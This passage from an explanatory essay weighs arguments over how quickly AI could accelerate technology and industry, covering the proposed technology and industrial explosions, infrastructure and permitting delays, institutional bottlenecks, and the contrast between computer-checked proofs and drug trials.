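Both sides cite doctors' use of chatbots as evidence. AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys asked different questions, and both are old. In both, the doctor still makes the decision and is responsible for it. This kind of use can spread quickly because the hospital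 doesn't have to change anything, so it is weak evidence about how soon hospitals would let AI treat patients by itself.

The argument about bold adopters is stronger for AI companies, governments and armed forces, the three groups that AI Futures Project cares about most. An AI company can rebuild its research around each new model without anyone else's permission, and Anthropic's records suggest that Anthropic does so. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to delay a capability takeoff that depends mainly on work inside AI companies.

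AI Futures Project also argues that learning from the real world need not be slow. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so an AI that learned as efficiently as they do would not need decades of practice. This is a good objection to treating the history of self-driving cars as a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn. But a self-driving car must also be shown to be safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes a great deal of driving to show that a car causes fewer of them than people do, however quickly it learned.

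AI has already supplied one important complement, software. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that general AI methods had not removed the need to write a product's code by hand. A social media company's recommendation system, for example, might need a million lines of ordinary code around its AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that AI now writes much of that code, including about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

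The same critique objects that adoption is slow because of institutions, not because of AI. That is a reason to doubt that AI is an ordinary technology, but it doesn't mean institutions will adopt AI any faster. The critique allows that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion".

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed argument that AI could do the research behind its own complements. They predict a "technology explosion", a large and lasting rise in the rate of technological progress. They think that once AI matches human researchers, the world will more likely than not make as much progress in under ten years as it would in a century at the recent pace.

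Their model has the same form as the equation for AI research described earlier, but covers technology in general. To get a century of progress in a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, companies can't make training runs larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold each year. Over ten years, AI research effort would grow almost ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

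Research also needs laboratories, materials and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 70 percent, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs the other 30 percent. If research were thinking alone, making progress ten times faster would take 22 times as much thinking. With physical inputs fixed, it would take about 80 times as much, and AI could easily supply the difference.

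This result depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs, which the formula sets to one. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the shares stayed the same, even unlimited thinking would speed up progress only about 2.5-fold until somebody built more laboratories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which more and more research has to wait for experiments that scientists can only do one after another. In this version, ten million times as much research effort raises annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent, still more than a tenfold increase. But this version doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear once it does.

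They give several reasons to expect physical limits to matter less than this. AI researchers could design each experiment very carefully, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to move workers into laboratories, and later to build robots to work there. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make much more than a century's worth of progress even if particle physics made none.

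The last of these reasons is the least convincing as a guide to economic effects, because in the weak-link models a huge advance in a few fields does little for output if other essential work stays slow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a measure that avoids this problem. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but expect this number to be low.

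### Smith's doubt about the dispute

Much of this argument assumes that fast effects depend on an intelligence explosion. The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, increasingly doubts that the debate should be about whether one will happen. He finds that almost every discussion of AI safety centres on whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it.

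An earlier essay on his blog, Noahpinion, gives economic reasons why raw intelligence may not be decisive. He thinks people may already be close to the limit on some kinds of thinking, such as judging what to do when information is scarce. AI could still raise productivity greatly, because companies can run many copies of it and it can handle far more data than people can. It might also find regularities in nature or society that are too complicated for anyone to understand but reliable enough to use.

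If Smith is right, AI could help supply its own complements without first becoming superintelligent. The speed of an economic takeoff would then depend less on recursive self-improvement and more on how quickly companies could build data centres, install sensors and buy robots. Self-improvement would still matter a great deal for military power and for control of the AI itself.

### Infrastructure

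AI needs chips, buildings to house them, and electricity. In the boldest version of the reply, AI and robots could eventually build all of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an "industrial explosion". If robots could do nearly all physical work, they could build more robots and factories, and the chips and power stations to run them, without more human workers.

They illustrate the speed with a calculation. Suppose a group of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of the factories work on this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

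Robots could pay for themselves even sooner. A robot that runs almost around the clock works about five times the hours of a full-time employee. If the employee earns $50,000 a year, the robot's work is worth about $250,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. That return would fall as robots became common and their work became cheaper.

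AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* starts from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It concludes that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. An interview published by the research group Forethought gives the same figure, even assuming heavy regulation, but it relies on the same method, so it adds little independent support.

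All of these estimates describe an economy in which robots can already do nearly everything, so they do not show how long it would take to get there. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect the start of an industrial explosion to be fairly gradual, because people would have to build the first capable robots.

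Until then, AI has to wait for ordinary construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, not counting permits. Epoch AI finds that companies in China usually build a new factory in ten to twelve months, and sometimes in as little as six to nine, while those in most Western countries need at least two years. Companies in both places can buy similar machinery, so much of the difference probably comes from permits, suppliers and experience rather than physical limits. Better planning could therefore save a Western company a lot of time, though perhaps not much more than a year per factory.

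Chips also depend on a less visible complement, the practical knowledge of the people who make the equipment. The machines that print the most advanced chips use mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that nobody could write down how Zeiss makes them, because the knowledge consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. Refining rare-earth metals depends on similar knowledge, and Chinese companies spent four decades learning to do it cheaply.

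Smith thinks AI could shorten this kind of learning. A refinery could use cameras and sensors to record everything its workers do, and an AI could look for small improvements, suggest a change and learn from the result. This is a plausible way for AI to supply a complement that used to take decades, but it is only a proposal so far. Each trial would still take as long as the chemical process does, so the AI would save time by choosing better trials and remembering the results of all earlier ones.

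Building a data centre also requires permission. AI can draft the application and find a site with spare power, but the town can still refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that any country that waived permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would face strong pressure to follow. That pressure is real, but the outdated air traffic control system shows that large losses do not always lead to reform.

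### Institutions

Before a hospital could let even a capable AI treat patients unsupervised, regulators would have to approve it as a medical device, professional bodies would have to revise their codes, and someone would have to accept liability for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor list these safeguards as reasons doctors have not handed their decisions to chatbots.

AI can speed up the preparation for such changes by drafting rules, comparing how other countries handle the same problem, assembling safety evidence and training staff. But it can't decide a lawsuit that nobody has brought yet, and an insurer needs a record of claims from years of use to price the risk of AI treatment. Simulated patients could provide an early estimate, but the insurer would have to trust the simulation.

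Other delays are waiting periods that people have chosen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days beforehand, however quickly anyone can read the documents. Lawmakers could shorten that period at once, but they might have good reasons not to, because waiting gives others time to object. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

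AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could overcome these obstacles by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, a prediction that *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes. But reform does not usually require that kind of persuasion. An AI that found a safe way to halve a review period would mostly need to show officials that the method worked. Officials who distrusted AI, or who faced blame for any accident, might still reject it.

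Governments can start on some complements before they need them. Narayanan recommends investing in open data, energy infrastructure and worker training. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI in government and to begin designing new institutions now. The two sides disagree about how fast AI will advance, but both think institutions will adapt too slowly if left alone.

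### Mathematical proofs and new drugs

How much AI can speed up science depends largely on how researchers check their results. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of the finite symmetry structures that mathematicians call groups. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, converted the human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

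People had already found the proof, and the agents supplied a complement to it, a reliable check that human referees could hardly have carried out line by line. AI can make discoveries too. Smith quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, while in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI improves this quickly wherever it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and he argues that AI research meets both conditions.

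In medicine, AI mostly can't replace experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken laboratories an enormous amount of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that experiments still reveal details missing from AlphaFold's predictions, including some that determine how a drug works. Researchers then have to test the drug in people.

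Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has reached that stage. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

| | Checking a proof | Testing a drug |
|---|---|---|
| What provides the answer | A computer program | Changes in patients' health |
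| Cost of a failed attempt | Some computing time | Money, time and possible harm to patients |
| What limits parallel attempts | Available computers | Patients, clinics and staff |
| Who has to agree | Nobody outside the project | Patients, doctors and regulators |
| Time in the example | 24 days | Three to four years from the start of Phase 3 |

AI can shorten the work before a drug trial, such as choosing a molecule and predicting a safe dose. It can also find suitable patients faster and write the application for approval. But it can't make a disease progress faster, so doctors must still wait to see whether the drug slows it. A reliable early sign of benefit, such as a change in a substance in the blood, could allow shorter trials, and AI might help to find one. Researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts patients' later health, which takes years.

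Long trials can delay faster progress without preventing it. Suppose AI raised the number of good drugs entering trials from 10 a year to 100, and each trial took four years. Patients would see no change for four years. After that, 100 drugs would finish trials each year instead of 10, if there were enough volunteers and clinics to test them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that a fixed delay of a few years postpones a technological acceleration but doesn't cancel it.

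Smith also quotes the writer Clifford Sosin, who thinks a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new ones. This is too strong if the AI can run experiments or persuade people to run them. Sosin's point does explain why AI made progress in mathematics first, since it can generate mathematical evidence inside a computer but has to wait for results from patients when developing drugs.

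### How far urgency shortens the wait

Wars and epidemics show how much faster people can build complements when they badly want them. During the Second World War, American car makers switched from civilian cars to aircraft, tanks and engines. Epoch AI compared a possible rush to build robots with this mobilisation and with the expansion of drone production after the war in Ukraine began. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before.

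Epoch AI calculates that such a push would cut the doubling time for production of four-legged robots to between five and eight months. Those figures imply a doubling time of about 11 months without the push. For more established types of robot, the doubling time would fall from about 22 months to between 10 and 16. Epoch AI does not know whether the wartime cases are an optimistic or pessimistic guide to robot production.

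Converting a factory is also easier than creating an industry. The car makers already had buildings, machine tools and skilled workers, and the government guaranteed that it would buy what they made. The Manhattan Project did create an industry quickly, but the government was its only customer. AI could help plan a conversion and train the workers, but a government would still have to place the orders and decide what civilians could go without.

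The Covid-19 vaccines are a more direct test of what faster thinking can achieve, because designing them took so little time. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. An AI that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week of those eleven months.

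Most of the speed had other causes. Scientists had spent years studying related viruses and the technique behind the vaccines. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could prepare for manufacturing while the trials were still running. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers soon had enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

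Even then, some of the delay was administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the FDA's committee met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its Phase 3 results, possibly because of the 15-day notice rule. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have produced an answer months earlier, but that depended on what regulators and the public would accept. Rentosertib's developers could not get results as quickly, even with the same money and urgency, because lung scarring usually worsens over months or years.
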